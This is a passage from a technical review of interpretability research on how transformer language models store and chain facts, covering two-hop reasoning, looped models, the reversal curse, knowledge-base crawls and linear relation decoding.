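The failure could have come from the first hop, if the model had not properly identified the bridge entity. To check, Zhang and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's output head to activations from earlier layers. By layer 5, the activation at the position of "state" gave Texas a high probability. From layer 6 on, the probability of Austin rose at the position of "capital".

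They then tested whether the model has one representation of Texas or a different one for each route to it. In the Dallas question, they replaced the layer-5 activation at "state" with the one the model computes for a different fact that also leads to Texas, such as "Houston, state". If the two are interchangeable, the model should still answer "Austin". They also replaced the activation at "capital" with one from a question that has a different answer, in case it already encoded Austin. Replacing the Texas activation with random noise lowered accuracy, which shows that the model uses it.

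Early in training the swap usually failed, so the model's representation of Texas depended on how the model had reached it. Swaps from practised facts began to work at about the time the model began to combine practised facts in new ways. Swaps from isolated facts began to work later, at about the time the model began to answer questions that start from an isolated fact. The match in timing is only a correlation, but the successful swaps are causal evidence that one representation of Texas can replace another.

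This is the closest these experiments come to a node in a graph. Every edge into Texas leads to much the same vector, and the next hop can start from that vector whichever edge led there. Two entities also had more similar vectors if they shared many neighbours or many types of incoming edge, but sharing types of outgoing edge made almost no difference. This gives the geometry reading some support, although few pairs of entities in a random graph overlap much.

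### A fact stored at the wrong depth

Zhang and colleagues trace the failure to which layers can look up each fact. When the model answers "Texas, capital", its lower layers look up Austin and its upper layers only pass the result to the output. In the two-hop question, the model doesn't identify Texas until layer 5, so layers 6 to 8 have to look up the capital. The two-hop training questions taught those layers to look up the practised facts, but nothing in training taught them to look up the isolated ones.

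Three experiments support this account. First, the team fitted a linear map from the layer-5 activation to the final one. The map worked almost perfectly for single facts, as expected if the upper layers only pass on a finished answer, but much less well for two-hop questions. Second, they blocked attention in layers 6 to 8. Cutting the link from the relation back to the subject had little effect on single facts, but cutting the link from the second relation back to the first reduced accuracy on two-hop questions to almost zero. Third, they trained the upper layers further on the isolated facts, using layer-5 activations as input and no two-hop examples. Accuracy rose substantially on both types of question that had failed.

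Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (*Loop, Think, & Generalize*, 2026) saw the same pattern in their own 8-layer model. The bridge entity was readable even when both facts were isolated, but the second hop still failed.

If this is right, the standard model stores isolated facts only in its lower layers but stores practised facts twice, like the theoretical design that repeats a lookup in every layer.

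### Running the same layers twice

A looped transformer passes its activations through the same set of layers two or more times, so what those layers have learned is available again on the second pass. Zhang and colleagues looped their model by giving its top half the same weights as its bottom half, and the last column of the table shows the results. Size matters, because a 4-layer looped model reached only about 10% accuracy when both facts were isolated. The method also worked on ordinary-language facts from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, although accuracy with two isolated facts fell to 66%.

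Kohli and colleagues varied the number of passes through a block of four layers. With one pass, the model failed completely on isolated facts. With two passes, it learned to combine them after about 7,000 rounds of training, and with four, after about 2,000. Looped models could also answer questions with more hops than any in their training data by running extra passes, but too many passes made the answers worse.

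Looping isn't always enough. In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test with two graphs of 500 entities each that shared relations but no entities. Their looped model was trained on two-hop questions about the first graph only. It answered 71.1% of new questions correctly on that graph and 8.3% on the second.

The bridge entity was not missing. After the first pass, the output head gave the correct bridge a probability of almost exactly 1 on both graphs. But the activation h pointed in a rather different direction from the embedding of that entity, e, which is the form in which the layers had learned to receive it. The cosine similarity (1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles) was about 0.3. So between the two passes, Fu and colleagues mixed in some of the embedding:

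h ← (1 − α) h + α e

With α = 0.1, accuracy on the second graph rose to 25.9%. With α around 0.5, accuracy was close to 100% on both graphs, with no further training. The DiscoLoop architecture builds in a similar mixing step. The result is also a reason for caution about probes, because a simple read-out identified the bridge perfectly in a model that mostly could not use it.

### Changing the data

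Changing the training data can also repair this failure, without looping. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, trained a standard 8-layer model on each individual fact a second time with a meaningless placeholder token, which moved the fact into the position that the second hop occupies in a two-hop question. On a graph of 200 entities, the model then learned to combine isolated facts fully, so the failure is not a fixed limit of the standard architecture.

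The model still failed when only the isolated facts appeared in the new format. It apparently needs practised facts in that format too, to connect the format to the two-hop questions. The model succeeded only partly when just some of the isolated facts appeared in the new format, and it failed on everything without two-hop training questions. Accuracy alone can't show whether the successful model stored a second copy of each fact or learned to share one copy.

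A model can also give correct two-hop answers without any chaining. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) reports that adding training data that map each bridge entity to itself is enough for models to answer two-hop questions about isolated facts, but that they tend to do so through a direct shortcut from subject to answer. Venuto and Venuto tried this method on their own more complex data, without two-hop training questions, and it did not work.

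Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, studied the same question in ordinary English. They wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with attributes such as a birthday and an employer, plus one friend and one enemy. A typical two-hop question asks for the birthday of someone's friend. One group of people also appeared in composed statements, such as a sentence about a friend's birthday. The others appeared only in plain biographies, and their friends and enemies also came from that second group.

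With biographies alone, a model correctly answered 97% of single-fact questions about the second group but only about 1% of two-hop questions. Increasing model size from 124 million to 774 million parameters did not help. The team then tried nine ways of adding composed statements about the first group. The best raised two-hop accuracy to 76% for people in that group who were left out of the later question-answering training. For the second group, two-hop accuracy stayed at 1 or 2% with all nine methods.

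Statements that always named the friend did not help on their own, but statements that left the friend unnamed did. The 76% may overstate how much the model was chaining facts, because the model had read composed statements about those same people and could have memorised some of them as separate facts. The team suspects that the models learned associations about particular people rather than a general procedure. The 1% corresponds to the bottom row of the table above, where both facts are isolated.

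### The reversal curse

The other classic failure involves a single edge. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) further trained existing models, including GPT-3, on facts about invented celebrities. When the training sentences always put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", the largest GPT-3 model gave the right name 96.7% of the time when asked who composed the piece. When the name always came first in training, the model almost never produced it from the description, and gave the right name no higher a probability than a random one. Neither rewording the training sentences nor using larger models helped.

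GPT-4 showed a similar gap on real facts. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent's name, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. This comparison is less controlled because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 was trained on. *Distilling Directional Verification* (2026) finds that pretrained models still have the problem, but that a model that can't name a parent's child can often recognise the relation when the sentence states it from child to parent.

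The way models learn partly explains the reversal curse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that next-token training on "A is B" rewards the model for predicting B after A, but never directly for predicting A after B. An early fix, *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024), added the missing direction by training models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. These models did much better on reversed questions, but they had seen both directions, so the result does not show that they can work out one from the other.

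### One record or two

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, asked what changes inside a model when the curse goes away. They compared three ways of training:

- next-token prediction, the usual method;
- masked training, in which the model fills in hidden words using the text on both sides;
- next-token prediction with a masked copy, in which the model reads a version of the sentence with gaps and then predicts the full sentence.

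Many facts in the training data appeared in both directions so that the model could learn that relations are reversible. The test facts appeared only as "A > B", and the model had to supply A when given B.

| Test facts | Next-token | Masked | Next-token with masked copy | Masking that never hides A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract symbols | Near 0% | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words | Near 0% | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
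| Invented celebrities | Near 0% | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

(On the last two sets the methods used different pretrained models, so the gap between the two middle columns may not be due to the method.)

In the last column, training never hid A, so the model never had to predict it, and reversal accuracy fell to 0%. Filling in A from "[hidden] > B" is close to answering the reversed question, so the masked methods seem to work by training each fact in both directions.

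To test whether a fact and its reverse share one record, the team compared their activations at the point where the answer is due, and found them far apart. They also trained a simple classifier to distinguish the difference between these two activations from the differences between activations for unrelated pairs of facts. For models trained with the masked copy, the classifier did no better than chance. For models trained with masked training, it mostly failed to distinguish reversals from other facts about the same entity. The team concludes that the models probably store the two directions separately, but allows that a more complicated, nonlinear link could exist.

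The activations are weaker evidence than the last column. When the model is about to answer, the answer to one question is B and the answer to the other is A, so the activations should differ even if both answers came from a single record.

Two-sided training does not fully prevent reversal failures either. *DiffER* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied a diffusion language model, which fills in hidden words in any order. After training on facts of the form "A's parent is B", the model answered "Who is A's parent?" correctly 92% of the time and "Who is B's child?" 47% of the time. It answered "Whose child is A?" correctly only 24% of the time, although the answer is the same as for the first question. Its training had included only one form of question, so some apparent reversal failures may be due to unfamiliar wording.

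### Reversal as a binding problem

In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) offer a different diagnosis. They trained standard transformers on invented facts, giving every entity its own embedding. The training data included every fact about one group of entities in both directions, but each fact about a second group in only one direction, chosen at random. The models learned to reverse the second group's facts, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98. This measure averages 1 divided by the rank of the right answer, so a score of 1 means that the right answer always came first.

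So a transformer can learn reversal from ordinary prediction without having to predict the source of the fact being reversed, though this one did have to predict the same entity in other facts. This limits how far Coda-Forno and colleagues' result generalises, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to say which difference matters.

When Wang and Sun gave each entity a two-token name and let other entities share each of those tokens, accuracy fell to 0.0%. One of the two causes they propose is inconsistency: a model recognises an entity as a subject in its lower layers and produces it as an answer in its upper layers, and nothing makes the two representations agree. Zhang and colleagues' two-hop failure also involves a gap between lower and upper layers.

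The other cause is entanglement, in which learning about one entity disturbs another with a similar name. Suppose a and b are the vectors for two entities, α and β are the hidden activations that their names produce in an MLP block, and gₐ and g_b are the gradients of the loss with respect to a and b. One training step of size η changes a by roughly

Δa = −η (α · α) gₐ − η (α · β) g_b

The second term is zero only if the two names activate different hidden units. If "Mary Stone" and "Mary Smith" activate some of the same units, a fact about one also shifts the vector for the other.

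To test the first cause, Wang and Sun built a model that predicts an entity's vector instead of its name, which pushes the recognised and predicted versions of the entity together. The model learned to reverse facts, but did worse as they added layers or made more entities share each token. Adding a memory layer that gives each name its own slot improved it a good deal. The memory layer did not help without vector prediction, so inconsistency between the two versions seems to be the main obstacle. Predicting vectors required knowing in advance where in the network the entities were represented, and the memory layer relied on each name belonging to exactly one entity.

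Names matter in larger models too. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on invented couples. They supplemented facts such as "The name of Alice's husband is Bob" with statements that carry no new information, such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". Accuracy on "The wife of Bob is" rose from near zero to about 50%. Accuracy was nearly 100% for one-token names and 10% for three-token names. The simpler statement "The name of Alice is Alice" did not work, and the model was also prone to the shortcut of naming Bob as his own wife.

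### A model whose facts do reverse

The strongest evidence that a transformer can hold facts in a reversible form comes from *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025). They invented 1,000 families of ten people each. For half of the families, they left the "father" and "mother" facts out of the training data, but the model could have inferred them from the "son", "daughter", "husband" and "wife" facts. All 27 models memorised their training data perfectly. The models trained with little weight decay failed on the missing facts, while those trained with more either got almost all of them right or still failed, depending only on the random seed.

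In a successful model, the team could describe each relation r by a matrix M_r that scores a pair of entity vectors:

score(s, r, o) = sᵀ M_r o

This form makes reversal easy. Since sᵀ M_r o = oᵀ M_rᵀ s, transposing the matrix for "husband" should give one for "wife", and it did. Multiplying the matrices for "husband" and "mother" also gave a working matrix for "father". In the middle layers, these matrices gave the right relative more than 95% of the time, compared with about a third for guessing within the family. An unsuccessful model lacked this structure.

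Kim and colleagues then edited the weights so that the model named a different husband for a woman. In the successful models, the answers about the new husband's wife and children usually changed to match. In the unsuccessful ones, the edited answer changed but these related answers almost never did, and the edit disturbed more unrelated facts. Across models, the accuracy of the matrices explained about 94% of the variation in how well edits spread. The single-store reading predicts this result, but it appeared only in some models trained on a small and perfectly regular world, and the team has not checked whether large pretrained models contain anything similar.

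### Whether these failures mean there is no graph

Berglund and colleagues contrast language models with a traditional knowledge graph, which treats "A is B" and "B is A" as equivalent. It is tempting to conclude that a model with the reversal curse has no graph inside it. That doesn't follow. Here is part of the Texas graph as a list of forward pointers:

(Dallas, state) → Texas

(Texas, capital) → Austin

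This is a graph with two labelled, directed edges. A program that can only look up one left-hand side and return what it points to can't find the place whose capital is Austin, because no left-hand side contains Austin. It also can't find the capital of the state that contains Dallas, because that takes two lookups. A model could likewise have the edges but be unable to search backwards or follow chains.

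The program could still check a guess such as Texas by looking up its capital and finding Austin. Similarly, the model can't name a parent's child but can recognise the relation from child to parent. Kim and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models couldn't answer an open-ended reversed question but could pick the right answer from a list.

The failures are not evidence for a graph either, since a set of unconnected associations would produce them too. They affect the four readings differently:

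- The description reading survives if one writes the answers down as directed edges and leaves out those the model can't produce. The diffusion model's trouble with rewording does it more harm than reversal does.
- The decoding reading requires only a map from subject to object, so a missing reverse direction doesn't count against it.
- The geometry reading is harder to judge, because even the path-star models with a clear geometry needed edges in both directions.
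- The single-store reading suffers most. A fact that the model could recall directly was often unavailable as a second hop or in reverse until training supplied that use separately, and the practised facts in Zhang and colleagues' model appear to have two records.

Looped transformers come much closer to having a single store of facts for chaining, as do Kim and colleagues' successful models for reversal. A standard transformer can evidently answer direct questions perfectly without such a store, and ordinary training does not reliably produce one.

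Separate records would also matter for uncertainty, because a model could assign conflicting probabilities to two logically equivalent statements. The GPT-3 models could complete many of the invented sentences in one direction, but in the other direction they gave the correct name no higher probability than a random name.

Large models train on text that states many facts in both directions and often states the result of chaining facts together. A model that stores several records of the same fact could therefore answer direct, reversed and two-hop questions correctly, and its answers would make it look as if it had only one record.

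## Reading relations out of trained models

Researchers don't know in advance which facts a model trained on the web contains, so they have to extract them by asking the model questions or decoding its activations. Asking questions works on any model, even if its weights are secret, but it reveals little about how the model stores facts. Decoding examines the model's internals, but the results are harder to interpret.

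### Graphs obtained by asking

In *Crawling the Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models*, Cohen, Geva and colleagues (2023) built graphs outward from a seed entity. If the seed is Texas, separate prompts are used to get other names for Texas, the relations that apply to it, and the object of each relation. The objects, such as Austin, then become new entities to ask about. Starting from dozens of seeds, they obtained graphs in which 82–92% of the triples were correct. The graphs were small, with under 100 triples per seed according to *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025).

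The GPTKB project runs a similar loop on a much larger scale, starting from the American engineer Vannevar Bush. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* describes the latest version, for which Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) crawled OpenAI's GPT-5.1 for 70 days at a cost of about $7,000 and obtained 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million entities. A human check of 200 triples against the web found 94.5% true and 2% false. The previous version, which Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) describe in *GPTKB v1.5*, has 100 million triples from GPT-4.1. Ghosh and colleagues had another language model compare a sample of those with search results, and it rated 75% as true. The models, crawling methods and judges all differ, so the difference between 94.5% and 75% does not measure progress between models.

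Much of the work in the latest version goes into deciding which node a name belongs to. For each new name, the program finds the five existing entities with the most similar names. It gives these to a language model along with the triple containing the new name, and the model picks one of the five or labels the name a new entity. For example, "Munich" in a triple about an actor's notable work is matched to the 2005 film rather than the city. This step reduces the number of eurozone members in the graph from 365 to 30, though the true number is 21. A database guarantees one node per entity, but here the program has to provide that property because the model's answers don't.

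The graphs also break rules that a database could enforce. In GPTKB v1.5, only 16% of the "spouse" triples appear in reverse. To find out whether the crawl had missed the others, Ghosh and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 directly for 100 of the missing spouses. It gave the right name 9% of the time, no answer 13% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise, which looks like the reversal curse.

Repeated crawls also return different graphs. Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, crawled GPT-4.1-mini ten times on each of three topics, with identical settings and randomness set to zero. On ancient Babylon, two runs typically shared a third of all the entity names that either produced. For runs of equal size, about half the names in one would also appear in the other. The overlap was higher for popular entities, and counting near-synonyms as matches raised it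 further. Some other models never finished. Llama 4 Scout had produced about 440,000 entities on Babylon, many of them invented or off topic, when the team stopped it after 96 hours. GPT-4.1-mini finished in about three hours with 1,700 entities.

The results of a crawl also depend on how the prompts are worded, as *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024) acknowledges, so a crawl gives only a lower bound on what the model knows. *GPTKB Studio* (2026) notes that each of the three large crawls ran only once, on one model, from one seed and in one language.

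Even a perfectly repeatable crawl would support only the description reading. The model is prompted for triples, so its output has the form of a graph whatever form the facts have inside the model. Existing crawls support this reading only in part, since they find a stable core of well-known facts but the other edges vary between runs.

### A linear map for each relation

The decoding interpretation requires a simple map from a subject's representation to the object's. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to estimate such maps from the model itself.

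Take the prompt "The capital of France is". Let s be the activation at the last token of "France" in a middle layer, and let o be the final activation, from which the output head produces "Paris". Everything the model does between the two is some complicated function F, with o = F(s). Close to a particular subject s₀, a straight-line approximation works:

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J (s − s₀)

J is the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly. The team computed this approximation for eight subjects of the same relation and averaged the results to get one matrix W and one constant vector b. The map for the relation is then

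f(s) = β W s + b

The factor β corrects for W underestimating how much the output changes from one subject to the next. For GPT-J, the best value was 2.25.

This method is less likely than a trained probe to find spurious patterns, because W and b come from the model's own derivatives at eight examples. If the map gives the right capital for a ninth country, the information must have been in that country's activation.

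The test set had 47 relations, covering facts, common sense, grammar and social stereotypes. For each subject, the team checked whether the map gave the same next token as the full model, using only facts that the model itself got right. Agreement averaged 59% for GPT-J. It fell to 17% with β set to 0, which leaves only the constant b, so the map gives the same answer for every subject. The map matched the model for most subjects in 48% of the relations.

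Results varied widely between relations. For capitals, agreement was between 84% and 87%, depending on the wording of the prompt. A constant guess would score about 4%, since the set had 24 countries, each with its own capital. For the chief executives of companies, no linear method the team tried got above 6%, although GPT-J could name dozens of them. A constant guess would do about as badly, because nearly every company has a different chief executive. The model evidently retrieves these names in a way that a single linear map does not capture.

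The maps did much worse when the team applied them to the subject's embedding, before any layer had processed it. So the early layers seem to add facts about France to its activation, and the map extracts them from there. This is consistent with the idea that large models may combine both kinds of memory. It also means a good linear map is not evidence of geometric memory in the embeddings.

### How much a guess would get right

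A decoder can score well without reading anything about the subject if most subjects share an answer. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, repeated the method on a newer open model, OLMo-3-7B. They do not report a majority-guess baseline (the score for always giving the most common answer), but their data allow rough estimates:

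| Relation | Map agrees with model | Always giving one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 88% | About 4% |
| Sport an athlete plays | 95% | At least 20% or so |
| Continent of a landmark | 92% | At least 20% or so |
| Native language of a person | 92% | 65% in a subset of 100 people |
| University a person attended | 59% | 59% |

The result for capitals is strong, but the one for universities is uninformative. The method scores only the first token of each answer, and the model's first token was "University" for 54 of the 91 people, so a map that produced this word for everyone would score 59%.

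Two other relations, the birth years and election years of presidents, at first scored 100%. Only the first token was scored, and the tokenizer puts a separate space before a number, so the map had matched the model only on the space. After a correction, the scores were 74% and 79%. Hernandez and colleagues also scored only first tokens, so some of their figures may have the same problem.

Rohweder and colleagues then asked why some relations decode better than others. For each subject, they used a prompt that names no relation, such as "France is known for", and measured how highly the model's internal state ranked the relation's object. Across 28 relations, this ranking correlated at 0.74 with how well the linear map worked. In six other models the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.69. A relation seems to decode well when the subject's name alone is enough for the model to rank the object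 highly, as with France and "Paris". The name of an actor's father does not rank highly for the actor, and the map for fathers matched the model only 7% of the time.

The number of training documents mentioning both subject and object also predicted which relations decode well, though less strongly (0.46). Both results suggest that the maps pick up strong associations, which are not necessarily labelled edges.

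### Relations or coarse properties

Christ and colleagues found that fewer than a million numbers were enough to represent the maps for 47 relations in GPT-J. If each map captured one edge label, the relations would need 47 distinct maps, containing 47 × 4,096², or about 788 million, numbers.

They used tensor networks, which are sets of small arrays that multiply together to produce a large one. The simplest kind shrinks the subject's vector from 4,096 numbers to, say, 100, applies a 100 × 100 matrix, and expands the result to 4,096 numbers again. All relations use the same shrinking and expanding steps. The small matrix for each relation is a weighted mix of, say, eight shared matrices, and a further array turns a vector for the relation into the eight weights. The total is

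4,096 × (100 + 8 + 100) + 8 × 100 × 100 = 931,968

Networks with fewer than a million parameters scored higher than the full set of separate maps, which had an average accuracy of 0.41. The networks had an advantage, because the team trained them on the answers, while each separate map came from only eight examples. The maps' average is lower than the figure from Hernandez and colleagues partly because it measures agreement with the true answer, not with the model's.

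Tests on subjects left out of training are more informative. On an extended set of 79 relations, the networks' average accuracy was 0.42, compared with 0.30 for always guessing the most common answer. The networks did better than this baseline on 49 relations, the same on 8 and worse on 22. They had therefore learned something that carries over to new subjects, but the baseline would achieve much of the same accuracy.

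The compression works partly because the maps overlap. When Christ and colleagues applied each map to the subjects of other relations, the relations fell into blocks whose maps were largely interchangeable. One block contained relations whose answer is a country, whether the subject was a landmark, a city or a language. In another, the maps for the stereotyped gender of an occupation, a university degree and a character trait could replace one another with an accuracy of about 0.65. That is not far above a majority guess, which gets at least 0.5 with two possible answers. The maps in a third block had little to do with meaning and copied the start of the subject's name, which gives the right answer for theorems named after mathematicians and chips named after their manufacturer.

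The networks could also produce maps for relations they had not been trained on, but only if a close equivalent was in the training set. Arithmetic was an exception. After training on relations such as "plus 6" and "minus 3", a network produced maps for new ones with an accuracy of 0.96, where always guessing the most common answer would almost always be wrong. Numbers have a regular order that the relations between people, companies and countries lack.

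An experiment by Rohweder and colleagues complicates the conclusion that the maps pick out only coarse properties. They chose 22 countries, such as Canada, whose capital is not their largest city and for which the model named both correctly. A map that extracted only "important city of this country" could not get both relations right. The researchers then split each map into its constant b and its subject term βWs, and combined the constant from one relation with the subject term from the other.

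| Constant b from | Subject term from | Correct answers out of 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | Capital | 12 capitals |
| Capital | Largest city | 12 capitals |
| Capital | None | 0 capitals |
| Largest city | Largest city | 12 largest cities |
| Largest city | Capital | 8 largest cities |
| Largest city | None | 0 largest cities |

A majority guess would get 1 out of 22. Most of the difference between the two relations is therefore in the constant, and the matrix mostly supplies country-specific information. The maps can distinguish two closely related relations, so they are not always as coarse as the blocks suggest. But the numbers are small, and the team chose β partly using some of the same countries.

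The result may arise because b favours capitals in general and βWs favours anything associated with the country. Ottawa scores well on both. The attention-only model of Nichani and colleagues finds answers in the same way. Some of the errors fit this explanation. For Ivory Coast and Morocco, the map sometimes gave Paris, which is a capital with strong links to both countries. If the explanation is right, a linear map can find many capitals even if the model has nothing like an edge from each country to its capital.

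### Vectors for entities

A knowledge graph needs entities as its nodes as well as relations as its edges. Hu and colleagues claim that language models have no native representation of entities, only of the strings that name them, but they did not test this. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski, 2025) presents evidence against the claim.

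Researchers took the activation at the last token of a name, for example the "t" of "Mandelbrot" (which one tokenizer splits into four tokens). They gave the model only this activation and one extra vector trained to make the model write out a name. The best models reproduced the full name up to 65% of the time. For random sequences of three tokens from the same texts, the figure was 9%, so the models process names differently from other strings. Activations from middle layers gave the best results, and a name's frequency in the training text mattered more than its length.

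These figures may overstate how much information the activation contains, because the model can use its weights to complete a name from a fragment, especially a common name that it saw often in training. They may also understate it, because the test counted "New York City" as wrong when the text said "NYC".

That strict scoring also leaves open whether the vectors behave like nodes. In a graph, "NYC" and "New York City" must map to the same node, while two people with the same surname must map to different ones. Rohweder and colleagues found cases where a model confused different entities with similar names. For the actor Barry Sobel, the model's internal state suggested "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which fit a Brazilian rabbi named Henry Sobel. For a star called "rho01 Cnc", it suggested machining, because CNC also stands for computerized numerical control. The last few tokens seem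 to determine which entity the model represents. When a decoder gives a wrong answer, it may therefore have read the relation correctly but from the wrong entity.

### A graph for each layer

Linear maps read out one relation at a time, whereas Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling LLMs*, used patching to read out whatever facts an activation might hold. They gave a model a claim to check and copied activations from that run into a second run, whose prompt asked for facts in a structured form. Repeating this for each layer produced a sequence of small graphs, which they call a dynamic knowledge graph. Graphs from early layers mostly contained information about individual words, and those from later layers contained more facts relevant to the claim.

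This sequence fits the evidence that early layers add facts to a subject's activation. But the second run uses the whole model, which could still retrieve Austin from its weights and output it even if the copied activation contained only the identity of Texas. A fact in the graph for layer 10 may therefore have been added during the second run. The triples also depend on the prompt, as they do in a crawl.

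### Graphs given in the prompt

Models can also form graph-shaped activations for a graph that was not in their training data. *In-Context Learning of Representations* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) placed unrelated words such as "apple" and "bird" on a grid or a ring. The prompt listed the words in the order of a random walk, in which each step goes to a neighbouring word. To continue the walk, the model had to predict a neighbour of the last word.

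With a short prompt, the activations reflected the ordinary meanings of the words. As the walk got longer, their arrangement changed fairly suddenly. When the team averaged the activations for each word and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most, the plot showed the grid or the ring. Neighbours on the grid or ring had moved closer together, much as they do in geometric memory, but this happened within a single prompt and with no change to the weights.

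When the words already had a strong order, as the days of the week do, the new graph appeared but did not displace that order. This is some evidence of a stored geometry, at least for a short and very familiar cycle.

A simpler way to continue the walk is to find earlier occurrences of the last word and copy a word that came next. The model would then always name a neighbour without working out the shape of the grid. If attention also blends each word's activation with those of the words around it, the activations of neighbours will become more similar as a side effect. A causal test in 2026 found both structure inference and this kind of local copying.

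Neither process depends on a stored graph of the words. The prompt supplies all the edges, and they are arbitrary, so the weights can't already contain them. The weights contain a general procedure that would work equally well for a different grid. Evidence about stored facts has to come from prompts that don't supply the relations being tested. If a prompt says that Dallas and Austin are both in Texas, and the activations for the two cities are then close together, the model may have computed that closeness from the text.

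### Readable but not used

Any of these methods can find information that the model does not use. Hernandez and colleagues wrote prompts that misled GPT-J, for instance by stating twice that the capital of England is Oslo and then starting the same sentence a third time. GPT-J completed only 2% of these prompts correctly. But when they applied the relation's linear map to the activation of the subject ("England"), the map's top answer was correct 54% of the time. The fact was often readable from the activation even though the model did not use it, presumably because the model copied the earlier sentences instead.

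To test whether the model ever uses what the maps read, the team ran them backwards. The prompt "Miles Davis plays the" normally leads to "trumpet". If o is the output vector for "trumpet" and o′ the one for "guitar", the map predicts that the answer will change if one adds

Δs = W⁻¹ (o′ − o)

to the activation of "Miles Davis". (In practice, the team used an approximate inverse that ignores the weakest directions of W, which are mostly noise.) The model then continued with "guitar". Across relations, such edits produced the intended answer 81% of the time on average. For the relations that the team examined layer by layer, they worked about as well as replacing the whole activation with that of a guitarist.

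So the information that the maps read can affect the answer. But the edits often worked even for relations where the map predicted the model's answers poorly. For people's occupations, the map matched the model 41–46% of the time, while edits succeeded 55–58% of the time. An edit shows that pushing an activation in some direction changes the output, but not that the model normally finds the answer by applying this map. An edit also lasts for only one prompt and leaves the weights unchanged, so it can't test the single-store reading.

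## Changing and disabling parts of trained models

Changing something inside a model and observing its answers gives stronger evidence than a read-out, which can find facts that the model doesn't use. The single-store reading is a claim about the weights, so testing it requires altering or disabling some of them and then asking the model for the same fact in several ways.

### Causes and false leads

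Disabling part of a model can show that the part affects its answers, but not what the part contains. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 MLP neurons that seemed to matter when a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered questions about capitals by choosing between two options, such as Paris and Stockholm. Setting the 12 neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right option by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons made almost no difference. The effect carried over to reworded questions and to questions about other countries.

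Zeroing these neurons removed a constant signal that the model needed for all the capital questions. When Yavuz instead gave them the values they take on other capital questions, the answers barely changed. Those values were nearly the same whichever country the question was about, so there was no sign that the neurons linked France to Paris. A convincing test for a stored fact therefore has to show that the model still recalls other facts of the same kind after the intervention.

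### Two kinds of graph

Researchers often draw what they find inside a model as a graph of computations, called a circuit, which is easy to confuse with a knowledge graph. The nodes of a circuit are parts of the model, such as neurons, attention heads or features, and an edge means that one part affects another while the model processes a prompt. In a knowledge graph, the nodes are things like Texas and Austin, and an edge is a relation like "capital".

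*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) presents a method for drawing graphs of the first kind for individual prompts. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses "knowledge circuit" to mean a part of the model's computation that is enough to reproduce a particular fact. Despite its name, a knowledge circuit doesn't imply a knowledge graph, because a model that had memorised "The capital of Texas is Austin" as a string of words would also have a circuit for producing it. Circuits become evidence about a graph of facts only when researchers compare them across questions. If the direct question about Texas and the two-hop question about Dallas both depend on the same component to get from Texas to Austin, that component behaves like an edge.

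### One cause behind many answers

The philosopher Martin Davies proposed a criterion in 1990 for when a system's answers have a common cause. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, applies it to language models. Davies was looking for something between two familiar cases. A program with explicit knowledge consults a rule that someone has written down in it. A system merely conforms to a rule if its answers fit the rule, whatever happens inside, which is close to the description reading. Davies called the middle case tacit knowledge and set three conditions for it:

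- Semantic description: the system's inputs and outputs have meanings.
- Causal systematicity: where a group of inputs and outputs shares a pattern of meaning, one mechanism inside the system (a "causal common factor") produces all of them.
- Syntactic structure: the inputs in the group share some internal property that sends them to that mechanism.

Two networks might both answer that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris however someone phrases the question, one by using a single mechanism for every phrasing and the other by memorising an answer to each phrasing separately. Because their answers are identical, only an intervention can tell them apart. Altering the mechanism in the first network changes every answer about the tower's location, while altering one memorised answer in the second changes only that answer.

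Davies thought neural networks would fail the third condition, because they represent a word slightly differently in each context, as with "coffee" in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that nearby vectors are enough, provided they lead to the same processing. That seems reasonable, but meeting the condition then depends mostly on causal systematicity, which only experiments can establish.

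The criterion also depends on the group of answers considered. A model could have a common factor for all phrasings of one open question but none that also covers true-or-false or two-hop questions. On the single-store reading, one common factor covers every answer that needs the fact.

### Editing a fact

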